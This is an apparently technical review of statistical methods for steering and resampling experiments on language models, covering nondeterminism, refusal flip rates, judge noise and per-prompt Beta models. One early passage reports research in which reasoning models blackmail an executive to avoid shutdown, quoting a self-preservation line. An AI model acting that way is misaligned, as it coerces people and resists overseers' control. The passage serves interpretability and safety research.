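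Some newer methods try to save effort by steering only at selected tokens. *Hesitation Has a Geometry* (2026) selects them by next-token entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the possible next tokens. But entropy can be high even when the choice of token doesn't affect the answer, as when "so" and "therefore" are about equally likely. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) compared several selection rules that each steered the same share of tokens. Steering the tokens whose activations were least aligned with the target changed behaviour the most, and an entropy rule did less well. Which tokens are steered clearly matters, but entropy is probably not the best way to select them.

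### Inserted and resampled sentences

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues argue in *Thought Branches* (2025) that a single chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's decision. In their test scenario, an AI assistant learns that a company executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail. They then resampled the rest of the text 100 times from every sentence, at T = 0.7 and top-p 0.95.

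Removing sentences about self-preservation from the chains hardly changed the rate of blackmail, though a reader of one transcript might well take a sentence such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" for the motive. Models often bring an idea back after an experimenter removes it, so the researchers kept resampling until it stayed away. For sentences about self-preservation, this took one to four rounds. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect on the rate of blackmail.

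The researchers then tried to discourage blackmail by adding sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concern or an alternative. They wrote some of these by hand or took them from other chains of thought. They got others by sampling many continuations at the insertion point and keeping those with the intended meaning. The handwritten and borrowed sentences had small and unstable effects on the final decision. The resampled sentences had larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail.

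A language model has no record of whether a sentence was handwritten or resampled, so the same tokens in the same context would lead to the same probabilities. The difference between the effects of handwritten and resampled sentences must therefore come from their wording and how well they fit the text before them. For example, "But I'm not sure" has little effect if nothing nearby is in doubt.

Resampled sentences do not always have an advantage. Macar and colleagues also classified what happened immediately after each added sentence, and repeated the test on math problems.

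| Task | Added sentence | No effect | Acknowledged only | Change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Blackmail | Resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |
| Mathematics | Handwritten | 9.2% | 26.2% | 64.7% |
| Mathematics | Resampled | 32.3% | 12.6% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the two kinds of sentence changed the immediate plan about equally often but had different effects on the final decision. In mathematics, the handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan more often. The researchers suggest this is because a mathematical correction depends less on its context, which seems plausible but is a guess.

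### When one response is enough

Macar and colleagues also argue that averaging over "a handful of seeds" is insufficient for causal claims, and for moderate effects they are right. In the tree, intervening on the first token raises the success rate from 30.5% to 50.7%. But with five responses per condition, the steered responses would do no better than the unsteered ones in 36% of experiments.

The claim is too strong as a general rule. Suppose all five responses fail without the intervention and all five succeed with it. If both conditions had the same success rate, this would happen at most once in 1,024 experiments. Five seeds are then enough to show that the intervention has an effect on that prompt, but not to measure the effect precisely or show that it works on other prompts.

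A single response can be enough once the remaining draws no longer affect the outcome. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) treats a chain of thought as converged when more than 98% of resampled continuations give the same answer. After that point, another continuation would add almost nothing about the answer. Finding that point requires resampling, because the answer in a confident-looking response may have had only a 54% chance of being sampled.

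One run is also enough for a claim about what the model computes on a given text, since the forward pass repeats almost exactly. Macar and colleagues make a similar exception for models that don't reason before answering. That exception should depend on the length of the response rather than the type of model, because a model that writes 100 tokens about an injected thought without reasoning first has still sampled 100 times.

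It is hard to say how often a single response would mislead, because several of these studies deliberately picked cases where the model's answers varied. Bogdan and colleagues used ten mathematics problems that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and Zur and colleagues chose their four questions similarly. The range of 0 to 63% across the GPT-3.5 tasks is a better guide, but it comes from an old model.

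Sometimes a response could end in different ways, but no single word decides which. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. They moved the opening sentences of the resulting chain of thought into a prompt without the hint, and resampled 100 times. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual.

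### Holding the earlier text fixed

Forks can distort tests of an intervention that starts partway through a response. Suppose the intervention starts after the first word and has no effect. If two of five steered runs happen to open with "Yes" but only one of five unsteered runs does, the expected success rates still differ by 17 points.

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing one opening, or prefix, and resampling from it both with and without the intervention. Every response then starts the same way, so chance differences in the opening cannot favour one condition. This also reduces noise. In the tree, the variance of a trial falls from 0.212 to 0.09 after "Yes" and to 0.048 after "I".

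Bogdan and colleagues used fixed prefixes to find a turning point in a model's reasoning about how many binary digits a hexadecimal number has. The model was at first heading toward the wrong answer, 20. In sentence 13, it proposed converting the number to decimal, and the share of continuations that reached the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. When the researchers instead made the model answer immediately after each sentence, they missed the importance of sentence 13, because the model had not yet done the calculation it proposed there.

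A result from one prefix applies only to that prefix. To estimate the average effect, an experimenter has to repeat the comparison on many prefixes, in proportion to how often the model produces them. Macar and colleagues did this most extensively in a study of how a model screens job applicants. They generated 500 chains of thought for each version of a CV, resampled only once from each sentence, and averaged over sentences with similar meanings. Even the most influential groups of sentences moved the rate of interview offers by less than eight percentage points. These averages give little information about any one response, but they are much less likely to depend on an unusual opening.

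Fixing the prefix also removes any effect the intervention would have had on the prefix itself. In the tree, the intervention on the first token only makes "Yes" more common. Success stays at 90% after "Yes" and 5% after "I", so the intervention would show no effect if the experimenter fixed that token. Lindsey's injections were already on when the response began, so measuring their full effect requires resampling from the first word. Fixed prefixes can then show how much of that effect comes from the opening and how much from what follows.

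## Variation between repeated runs, including runs at temperature zero

Repeating a prompt at temperature zero often produces different responses, even though greedy decoding uses no random numbers. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a very large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. The most common one appeared only 78 times.

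All 1,000 responses were generated without random sampling, and they were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City".

### How rounding changes a greedy response

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. A language model's forward pass contains a huge number of long sums, so small rounding differences are common.

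The size of the rounding differences depends on the number format. BF16, a common 16-bit format for running models, has 7 binary digits for the fractional part of a number, while FP16 has 10 and FP32 has 23. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found that the smallest rounding differences in the logits were exactly eight times as large in BF16 as in FP16, as expected with three fewer binary digits.

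Researchers disagree about what changes the order of the sums. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute it to parallel threads on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most models, which can finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for language models. On a GPU, the same matrix multiplication gave exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row, and a typical forward pass contains no operation that depends on which thread finishes first.

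The batch size, which is the number of requests a server processes together, does vary. The software divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes to keep the hardware busy, so a response can depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's measurements support this account. When they ran each text through a small model twice on its own, no token changed, but some did when they put the same text in a batch of 32. The type and number of GPUs also affect the order of addition.

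A rounding difference changes a greedy response only if the top two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one hardware set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how common such near-ties are. The median gap between the top two logits was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, while switching to another type of GPU under BF16 typically moved the gap by only 0.063. But about 1% of tokens had a gap below 0.1, and a long response contains many tokens. If each token flips with probability p, a response of L tokens changes with probability

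1 − (1 − p)^L

Their measurements imply a p of very roughly 0.003. At that rate, 26% of 100-token responses would change, and 95% of 1,000-token responses.

### How often repeated greedy runs differ

Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four benchmarks using three types of GPU. Under BF16, the greedy response differed between at least two GPU types for 31–100% of problems. On a single type of GPU, 6–25% of pairs of runs differed in ten of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, and no pairs differed in the other two.

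Responses with different text can still reach the same answer. Yuan and colleagues compared 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. More than 90% of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's greedy responses to a set of mathematics problems diverged somewhere under BF16, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was about one percentage point. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, the standard deviation was nine points. A model of similar size that doesn't write a long chain of thought varied by less than two points on the same 30 problems. Rounding is therefore likely to matter less for the short responses in concept injection than for long reasoning.

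This variation is also easy to mismeasure. In one model that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested, batch size did not affect the gap between the top two logits when the texts were 512 tokens long. With 384-token texts, batches of 8 or 16 changed the gap at more than half of the steps. Someone who tested only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that the model was repeatable. Cooper and colleagues found that variation can also be overestimated, because the standard prompt format for Llama 3.2 includes the current date. When their runs spanned two days, the change of date alone made up to 37.6% of problems appear to give different responses on different GPUs.

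In an intervention experiment, rounding can change a greedy response, and the researcher may wrongly attribute the change to the intervention. A simple check is to run the condition without the intervention twice, at two batch sizes, and count how many responses change. Rounding can easily produce a large effect on a single prompt, but it is unlikely to produce a large average effect over many prompts, because there is no reason to expect it to favour one condition.

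Rounding matters much less for success rates under sampling. At T = 1, a logit shift of 0.063 changes the probability of "Yes" by at most 1.6 percentage points, even at a near-tie.

Yuan and colleagues give mixed evidence for their claim that low precision also makes sampled results less reliable. With 16 samples per problem on AIME'24, the reasoning model's average accuracy varied between set-ups by 1.7 points under BF16 and 1.2 under FP32. With 64 samples, it varied by 0.4 under BF16 and 0.7 under FP32. If sampling gave each response a variance of 0.1, sampling noise alone would produce a spread of 1.4 points with 16 samples and 0.7 with 64, so rounding may account for little of the observed variation.

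### Ways to make runs repeatable

Researchers who run models on their own hardware have several options:

- Running the whole model in FP32 makes flips very rare. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 320 flips in 32,640 steps under BF16, 45 under FP16 and none under FP32. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single greedy run, although it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16.
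- LayerCast, a method from Yuan and colleagues, stores most weights in BF16 but does the arithmetic in FP32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of responses diverged.
- Batch-invariant kernels are GPU routines that add numbers in the same order at every batch size. With them, all 1,000 Feynman responses were identical. In a separate speed test, generation took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version built into SGLang, a program for serving models.
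- ReproFuse, from Cooper and colleagues, also fixes the order across GPU types for the largest part of the computation. In their tests, only one problem still gave different responses on different GPUs, and ReproFuse was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead trained a model to have fewer near-ties, which reduced the share of responses that changed with batch size from 54% to 38%. The method is of little use in interpretability because it alters the model under study.

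Someone who uses a model through a company's servers has none of these options. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed usually can't remove this kind of variation there, because the user doesn't control the batches.

### Refusals across seeds and temperatures

The largest of these studies to compare repeated greedy and sampled runs on the same prompts is *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), which examines refusals. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests from two standard collections to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, giving 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Larsen counted a flip whenever the responses to one prompt did not all get the same label.

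| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Each temperature column shows the percentage of prompts with a flip among five runs. Sampling adds instability, but some remains at temperature zero. For Qwen 3 8B, the flip rate under greedy decoding was almost two thirds of the rate at T = 1.

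Flips were more common for some kinds of prompt than for others. In a closer analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses shared a label. Of the 112 requests for copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, so the categories are rough, but a difference this large is unlikely to be an artefact of the sorting.

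Larsen also asked how many runs an experimenter needs to get the right label for a prompt, defined as the most common label across all runs. The table shows how often a smaller number of runs gave that label for Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge.

| Runs used | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | Temperatures pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
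| 3 | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.3% |
| 10 | | | | | 97.8% |

Larsen recommends one run under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones and ten when pooling temperatures. These numbers are probably too low, because the runs being tested also helped determine which label counted as correct. Each temperature had only five runs, so the majority of all five matches that label by construction, as Larsen notes. If a prompt's label were a coin toss between two options, a single run would match the majority of its own set of five 69% of the time, but the majority of a fresh set only 50% of the time.

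The advice also doesn't directly apply to intervention experiments. If an intervention raises a model's compliance with a request from 5% to 30%, "refusal" is the most common label in both conditions. Three runs may be enough to find that label but are far too few to detect the change.

Larsen did not intervene on activations, so the flip rates show how unstable a condition without an intervention can be, but not how consistent an intervention's effect is. Larger models may also behave differently. The labels are uncertain too, since the two judges agreed on only 89% of the responses they both scored. Much of this agreement could have arisen by chance, because most responses were refusals. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.62.

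### Noise from the judge

A judge can give different verdicts on the same response, which then looks like inconsistency in the model being tested. Having the judge score each response several times separates the judge's variation from the model's.

Larsen could partly separate the judge's inconsistency from the model's without any extra scoring, because all five greedy responses were identical, character for character, on 643 prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and 154 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Claude, the judge, still gave mixed labels on 1 of the 643 and 9 of the 154, so at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at T = 0 came from the judge alone.

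The true number could be much higher, because if the judge were equally inconsistent on the other 722 prompts, that alone would produce about 42 more. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed. It is unclear why the judge was so much more consistent on Llama's responses, but the difference means that a judge's noise on one model doesn't reliably predict its noise on another.

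Tests of other judges found more noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times each at T = 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, which are hard to judge. The order of the two responses also changed at random, so some of the disagreement may reflect a preference for whichever came first. On average, a majority vote needed 11 verdicts to match the 50-verdict majority 95% of the time. Setting the judge's temperature to zero reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable judge on a chat benchmark gave the same judgment in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

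To see how much of the variance comes from the judge, let q be the share of passes a response would get if the judge scored it without end. For repeated responses to one prompt, the variance of a single verdict is

Var(q) + average of q(1 − q)

where the first term comes from differences between the responses and the second from the judge. Suppose half of the responses to a prompt have q = 0.95 and the other half have q = 0.05. The total variance is 0.25, of which 0.2025 comes from the responses and 0.0475, or 19%, from the judge. Two independent verdicts on each response are enough to estimate the judge's part, because they disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). Half the average disagreement rate is therefore the judge's contribution.

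Noise in a judge model's scores matters less when they are averaged over many responses. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, used GPT-4o mini to score 200 items per task ten times. The uncertainty in the mean scores was small compared with the range across all models, but about as large as the gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

Rescoring with the same judge reveals only random errors, because a judge that is consistently too strict will give the same wrong verdict each time. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 1,580 responses as refusals that Claude labelled as partial compliance, while the reverse happened only 197 times. That imbalance suggests that the two judges apply different standards, which rescoring with either one alone would not reveal.

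### Why flip rates from different studies don't compare

The more often an experimenter runs a prompt, the more likely it is that at least one run differs from the rest. If θ is a prompt's long-run success rate, the probability of seeing both a success and a failure in n independent runs is

1 − θ^n − (1 − θ)^n

| θ | 2 runs | 5 runs | 20 runs | 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
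| 0.05 | 10% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 67% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 94% | 100% | 100% |

A prompt with θ = 0.05 shows a flip in 23% of sets of five runs and in 64% of sets of 20, even though the model is the same. This partly explains why Qwen 3 8B's flip rate is 27.7% over all 20 runs but no higher than 18.6% at any single temperature. The 20 runs also mix four temperatures, which can add more flips.

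A flip rate also can't show whether many prompts are slightly unstable or a few are very unstable. If every prompt had θ = 0.05, 23% would flip in five runs. If a quarter of the prompts had θ = 0.5 and the rest never varied, about 23% would still flip. But with 20 runs, the flip rate would be 64% in the first case and 25% in the second.

The flip rate also depends on the number of possible labels. Larsen's average over all 20 runs was 24.9% with three labels. With two labels, it fell to 17.8% when partial compliance counted as compliance and to 11.4% when partial compliance counted as refusal.

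Other studies define flip rate differently. Yagubyan defines it as the share of runs that differ from the majority, which for θ = 0.05 is about 5% instead of 23%. Figures for greedy decoding aren't directly comparable either. Yuan and colleagues looked for any difference among 12 set-ups and Cooper and colleagues among three types of GPU, so their percentages would differ even if the hardware noise were identical.

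The probability that two runs of the same prompt disagree, 2θ(1 − θ), is easier to compare. If k of n runs succeed, an unbiased estimate of it is

2k(n − k) / (n(n − 1))

For θ = 0.05, the share of pairs of runs that differ averages 9.5%, whether the experimenter uses five runs or 20. More runs only make the estimate more precise. Cooper and colleagues report this share for their results on a single type of GPU.

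## Treating success as a probability for each prompt

Each prompt has a long-run success rate, θ, which can't be measured from a single response. Statisticians model each response as a coin toss that succeeds with probability θ, and they also model how θ varies across prompts. Fitting this model to repeated responses estimates how much of the inconsistency comes from sampling and how much from differences between prompts.

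### The model and its two sources of variance

Let y_ij be 1 if response j to prompt i succeeds and 0 if it fails. The model is

θ_i ~ Beta(a, b)

y_ij ~ Bernoulli(θ_i)

The first line draws a success probability θ_i for each prompt i from a Beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two positive parameters, a and b. The second line makes each response to prompt i succeed with probability θ_i, independently of the other responses. The mean of the Beta distribution is μ = a/(a + b), and the sum a + b controls how similar the prompts' success probabilities are, with a large sum putting them all close to the mean. If a and b are both below 1, most prompts have a θ_i near 0 or near 1.

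Since y is either 0 or 1, y² equals y, and the variance of a random response to a random prompt is μ − μ². Writing E for the average over prompts, we can add and subtract E[θ²]:

μ − μ² = (E[θ²] − μ²) + (μ − E[θ²])

Var(y) = Var(θ) + E[θ(1 − θ)]

Var(θ) is the between-prompt variance, which Wang calls data noise, and E[θ(1 − θ)] is the within-prompt variance, which he calls prediction noise. A prompt contributes most to the within-prompt variance when θ is 0.5 and nothing when θ is 0 or 1. This split holds for any distribution of θ. For a Beta(a, b) distribution, the between-prompt share of the total variance is 1/(a + b + 1).

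All four distributions below have a mean of 0.2 and a total variance of 0.16.

| Distribution of θ | Between prompts | Within prompts | Between-prompt share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every θ = 0.2 | 0 | 0.160 | 0% |
| Beta(4, 16) | 0.008 | 0.152 | 5% |
| Beta(0.2, 0.8) | 0.080 | 0.080 | 50% |
| One prompt in five always works | 0.160 | 0 | 100% |

### Why one sample per prompt is not enough

Suppose an experimenter picks prompts at random and samples each one once. The chance that a randomly picked prompt succeeds is the average of θ over all the prompts it might have been:

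P(y_i = 1) = E[θ_i] = μ

The prompts are independent draws, so any particular sequence of N results with k successes has probability

μ^k × (1 − μ)^(N − k)

With one sample per prompt, the probability of any set of results depends only on μ, the mean of θ. Suppose every prompt succeeds 20% of the time, or one prompt in five always succeeds and the rest never do. Both cases give every possible set of results the same probability, so no analysis of those results can tell them apart. Adding prompts doesn't help, because 10,000 prompts sampled once each would give a very precise estimate of μ but no information about the spread of θ.

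Knowing something about the prompts helps a little. If food words succeed 50% of the time and other words 5% of the time, θ must differ between the two groups. But one sample per prompt still can't show whether θ differs among the food words.

Sampling each prompt twice reveals the difference, because both samples succeed with probability E[θ²] = μ² + Var(θ). This probability is 4% if every prompt has θ = 0.2, 12% if θ follows Beta(0.2, 0.8), and 20% if one prompt in five always works and the others never do.

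*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) proves a general version of this. With t samples per prompt, the results depend only on the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θ^t. Two samples per prompt therefore give the mean and variance of θ but not the shape of its distribution. Suppose a third of prompts have θ = 0.6 and the rest have θ = 0. This distribution has the same mean and variance as Beta(0.2, 0.8), so two samples per prompt could not distinguish them, even though only the Beta distribution includes prompts that almost always succeed.

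Medical researchers have the same problem when they try to identify which patients a drug helps. *Response heterogeneity*, an article on personalised medicine in psychiatry and chronic pain, warns against labelling individual patients in a conventional trial as responders or non-responders. The equivalent mistake in a steering experiment is to run each prompt once with the intervention and once without, then call those that went from failure to success "steerable". If every θ were 0.2 in both conditions, the intervention would have no effect, yet 16% of prompts would go from failure to success by chance and another 16% from success to failure.

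*Submitted for Your Consideration* proposes a trial in which each patient receives each treatment several times. Under mild assumptions, the results would give the average effect, how much it varies between patients, and the share of true non-responders. Such trials are hard to run on people. Wang points out that humans can't completely forget their previous thoughts and that nobody can undo a treatment, whereas a language model can answer the same question from scratch any number of times.

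### Fifty prompts with ten samples each

Suppose an experimenter samples 50 prompts ten times each and finds an overall success rate of 20%. The table shows how many prompts to expect at each level of success.

| Successes out of 10 | Every θ = 0.2 | Beta(0.2, 0.8) | One in five always works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 26.9 | 40 |
| 1–3 | 38.6 | 11.4 | 0 |
| 4–6 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 7–9 | 0.04 | 4.5 | 0 |
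| 10 | 0.00001 or less | 1.7 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of observed rates | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

If every prompt has the same θ, sampling alone spreads the observed rates from 0 to about 50%. A researcher who saw one concept at 50% and another at 0% might look inside the model for a cause that doesn't exist. Under Beta(0.2, 0.8), about 27 prompts never succeed and a few succeed nearly every time, which sampling alone could not produce.

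Beta(0.2, 0.8) is a realistic choice. Wang found that Beta(p, 1 − p), where p is the average accuracy, fits the spread of accuracy over benchmark questions well. But he pooled answers from many models with similar accuracy, so the fit may not hold for each individual model, and he measured correct answers rather than the effects of interventions. The formula also can't hold at every temperature, because a and b always add up to 1, which would fix the between-prompt share at 50%.

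### Testing for differences and estimating their size

To test whether prompts differ at all, an experimenter can compare the spread of the observed rates with the spread that sampling would produce alone. Let p̂_i be the observed rate for prompt i, p̄ the overall rate, and n the number of samples per prompt. The usual statistic is

X² = Σ n(p̂_i − p̄)² / (p̄(1 − p̄))

If all 50 prompts have the same θ, X² averages about 49 and exceeds 66 only about 5% of the time. In the Beta(0.2, 0.8) example, it would be around 270. The values 49 and 66 are approximate when each prompt has only a couple of expected successes. It is safer to shuffle all 500 outcomes among the prompts several thousand times and count how often the shuffled X² is at least as large as the real one. With only two samples per prompt, Beta(0.2, 0.8) would give an average X² of about 74, so the test could easily miss a large difference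 between prompts.

The size of the difference matters more than whether the test detects one. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, estimate the two variances with

W = average of n/(n − 1) × p̂_i(1 − p̂_i)

B = variance of the p̂_i − W/n

W estimates the within-prompt variance and equals half the average disagreement between pairs of runs. B estimates the between-prompt variance. Subtracting W/n is necessary because the observed rates vary more than the true ones. If every θ is 0.2 and each prompt has two samples, the observed rates have a variance of 0.08. Without either correction, half of the total variance would appear to come from differences between prompts, even though there are none.

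Adding prompts does not remove this bias, because every prompt's estimate has it. Wang tested it with five samples per question on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. In a comparison of two models, the uncorrected estimate of the between-question variance had a typical error of 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. The bias was large because the true between-question variance was small compared with the sampling variance.

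The between-prompt share is B/(B + W), which statisticians call the intraclass correlation. The estimate of B can be negative when the prompts are nearly alike. This is normal when subtracting one noisy number from another, and it means the data show no sign of a difference between prompts.

Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, mostly at T = 0.3. For the 14 models with consistent settings, the between-problem share ranged from 59% to 95%, with a median of 74%. Two runs per problem were enough to estimate this share to within about ten percentage points on average. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports shares from 30% to 77% across models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and multi-step reasoning.

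These shares depend on the choice of prompts as well as on the model. If an experimenter replaces prompts of medium difficulty with very easy and very hard ones, the between-prompt share rises even though the model hasn't changed. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) warns that pooling raw scores from several tasks counts differences between tasks as differences between the systems under test, which raises the pooled share above the share for any single task. A steering study that pools weak and strong injections and treats each combination of prompt and strength as a separate item would have the same problem.

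### Shrinking extreme rates towards the mean

A prompt that succeeds in two samples out of two has an observed rate of 100%, but few people would bet on it succeeding every time. The Beta model gives a better estimate. If θ has the distribution Beta(a, b) before sampling and k of n samples succeed, its distribution afterwards is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), with mean

(a + k)/(a + b + n)

This is a weighted average of the observed rate and the prior mean, in which the prior counts as much as a + b extra samples. The estimate therefore moves towards the overall mean, a correction called shrinkage.

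| Observed successes | Prior Beta(4, 16) | Prior Beta(0.2, 0.8) | Uniform prior, Beta(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 18% | 7% | 25% |
| 2 of 2 | 27% | 73% | 75% |
| 0 of 10 | 13% | 2% | 8% |
| 10 of 10 | 47% | 93% | 92% |

If most prompts have similar success rates, as under Beta(4, 16), even ten successes out of ten should leave an experimenter doubtful that this prompt always works. If most prompts work almost always or almost never, ten out of ten is good evidence that this one almost always works. Tian and colleagues illustrate this with coins. If many coins are each tossed twice, and each of the four possible sequences of heads and tails turns up on about a quarter of them, nearly all the coins must be fair, so a coin that landed heads twice is probably fair too.

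The prior can come from the same data. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) finds the a and b that make a model's results on 57 problems most likely, then uses that prior to estimate the success rate on each problem. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) first predicts each question's success probability with a separate model and centres the Beta distribution on that prediction, so the distribution only has to describe the differences between questions that the prediction misses. This approach seems good for concept injection if features of a concept, such as how common the word is, help predict detection.

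A uniform prior is simple but can distort results when most prompts fail. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) compared several estimates of the success rate on a security test with 25 samples per prompt. The plain average was 4%, but applying a separate uniform prior to each prompt gave 7%. The prior alone accounts for the gap, because it estimates the success rate of a prompt with k successes as (k + 1)/27, which turns an average of 4% into 7.4%.

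Shrunken rates are better estimates for individual prompts, but they understate how much prompts differ. With ten samples per prompt and θ drawn from Beta(0.2, 0.8), the true θ values have a variance of 0.080, compared with 0.088 for the observed rates and 0.073 for the shrunken rates. An experimenter should calculate B from the observed rates.

### Adding the intervention

The Beta model describes one condition at a time. To compare conditions, researchers often use a mixed logistic model, which works with the logarithm of the odds:

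log(θ_ic / (1 − θ_ic)) = α + u_i + (δ + v_i) × x_c

Here x_c is 1 with the intervention and 0 without it. The baseline α describes a typical prompt, and u_i is how far prompt i departs from it. The average effect of the intervention is δ, and v_i is how far its effect on prompt i departs from that average. In the model, u and v follow normal distributions with mean zero, and their standard deviations, σ_u and σ_v, are estimated from the results. The model should also allow u and v to be correlated, because an intervention may work better on prompts that were already close to succeeding.

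For a one-token answer at T = 1, the log-odds are the logit margin, so δ is the average amount the intervention adds to that margin. At other temperatures, δ is that amount divided by T. The standard deviation σ_v measures how much the intervention's effect varies from prompt to prompt.

In the earlier example of five prompts with margins from −4 to −0.5, an intervention added 2 logits to each margin. This multiplied every prompt's odds of success by 7.4, so in the mixed model δ is 2 and σ_v is zero, even though the increases in success rate ranged from 10 to 44 percentage points. Leaving out u_i would understate the effect on every prompt, because the average success rate over the five prompts rises from 14% to 44%, which multiplies the odds by only 4.8.

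Someone who wants to know how often an intervention will work in practice needs its effect in percentage points rather than logits. The model gives this by predicting both success rates for each prompt and averaging the differences. When a prompt fails every time in both conditions, its samples provide little information about the intervention's effect. Adding 2 logits to a margin of −10 raises the success rate from 0.005% to 0.03%, and ten samples would almost certainly include no successes at either rate. For such prompts, the estimate of v_i comes mostly from the assumption of a normal distribution.

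Estimating σ_v requires repeated samples of the same prompts in both conditions, for the same reason that estimating Var(θ) requires them in one.

### How recent evaluations use these models

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, estimate θ separately for each prompt with a Beta prior, so they can estimate how many prompts have a θ above some threshold, which an average can't show. On the 80 opening questions of MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, a judge preferred GPT-4o mini's answer to GPT-4.1 nano's about half the time overall. But 50 samples per question showed that GPT-4o mini won more than 75% of the time on 23 questions, and GPT-4.1 nano did so on about 20 others.

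A single greedy run can also misidentify hard prompts. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, an AI agent failed 4 of 15 tasks in its greedy run. When the researchers sampled each task 15 times, the agent completed two of those four at least ten times each.

Their claim that a single run overstates reliability is less convincing in the form they give it. On GAIA, the model answered 17 of 27 questions correctly in one greedy run, while only about 6 questions had a θ above 0.9. These counts measure different things, because the model usually answers a question with θ = 0.7 correctly in a single run, yet that question is below the threshold. It is fairer to compare the average success rates, which were 63% for the greedy run and 54% for the estimate from sampling. Some of that gap may reflect the change of decoding method.

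Kher and colleagues treat prompts as independent, so results on one prompt do not affect the estimate for another. Llewellyn and colleagues group similar prompts and give each group a single θ. They turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group prompts whose embeddings are close. The number of groups is unknown, so they try many groupings and give more weight to those that make the observed results more likely. They evaluated this method on four security tests with two small open models, at T = 0.75.

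Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Grouping prompts also reduced the error in predicting results on held-out prompts by 4% to 73%. That test probably favours grouping, because the researchers used human labels to spread each kind of prompt evenly over the training and test sets. It shows that the method can predict results on new prompts of a familiar kind, but it didn't test new kinds of prompt.

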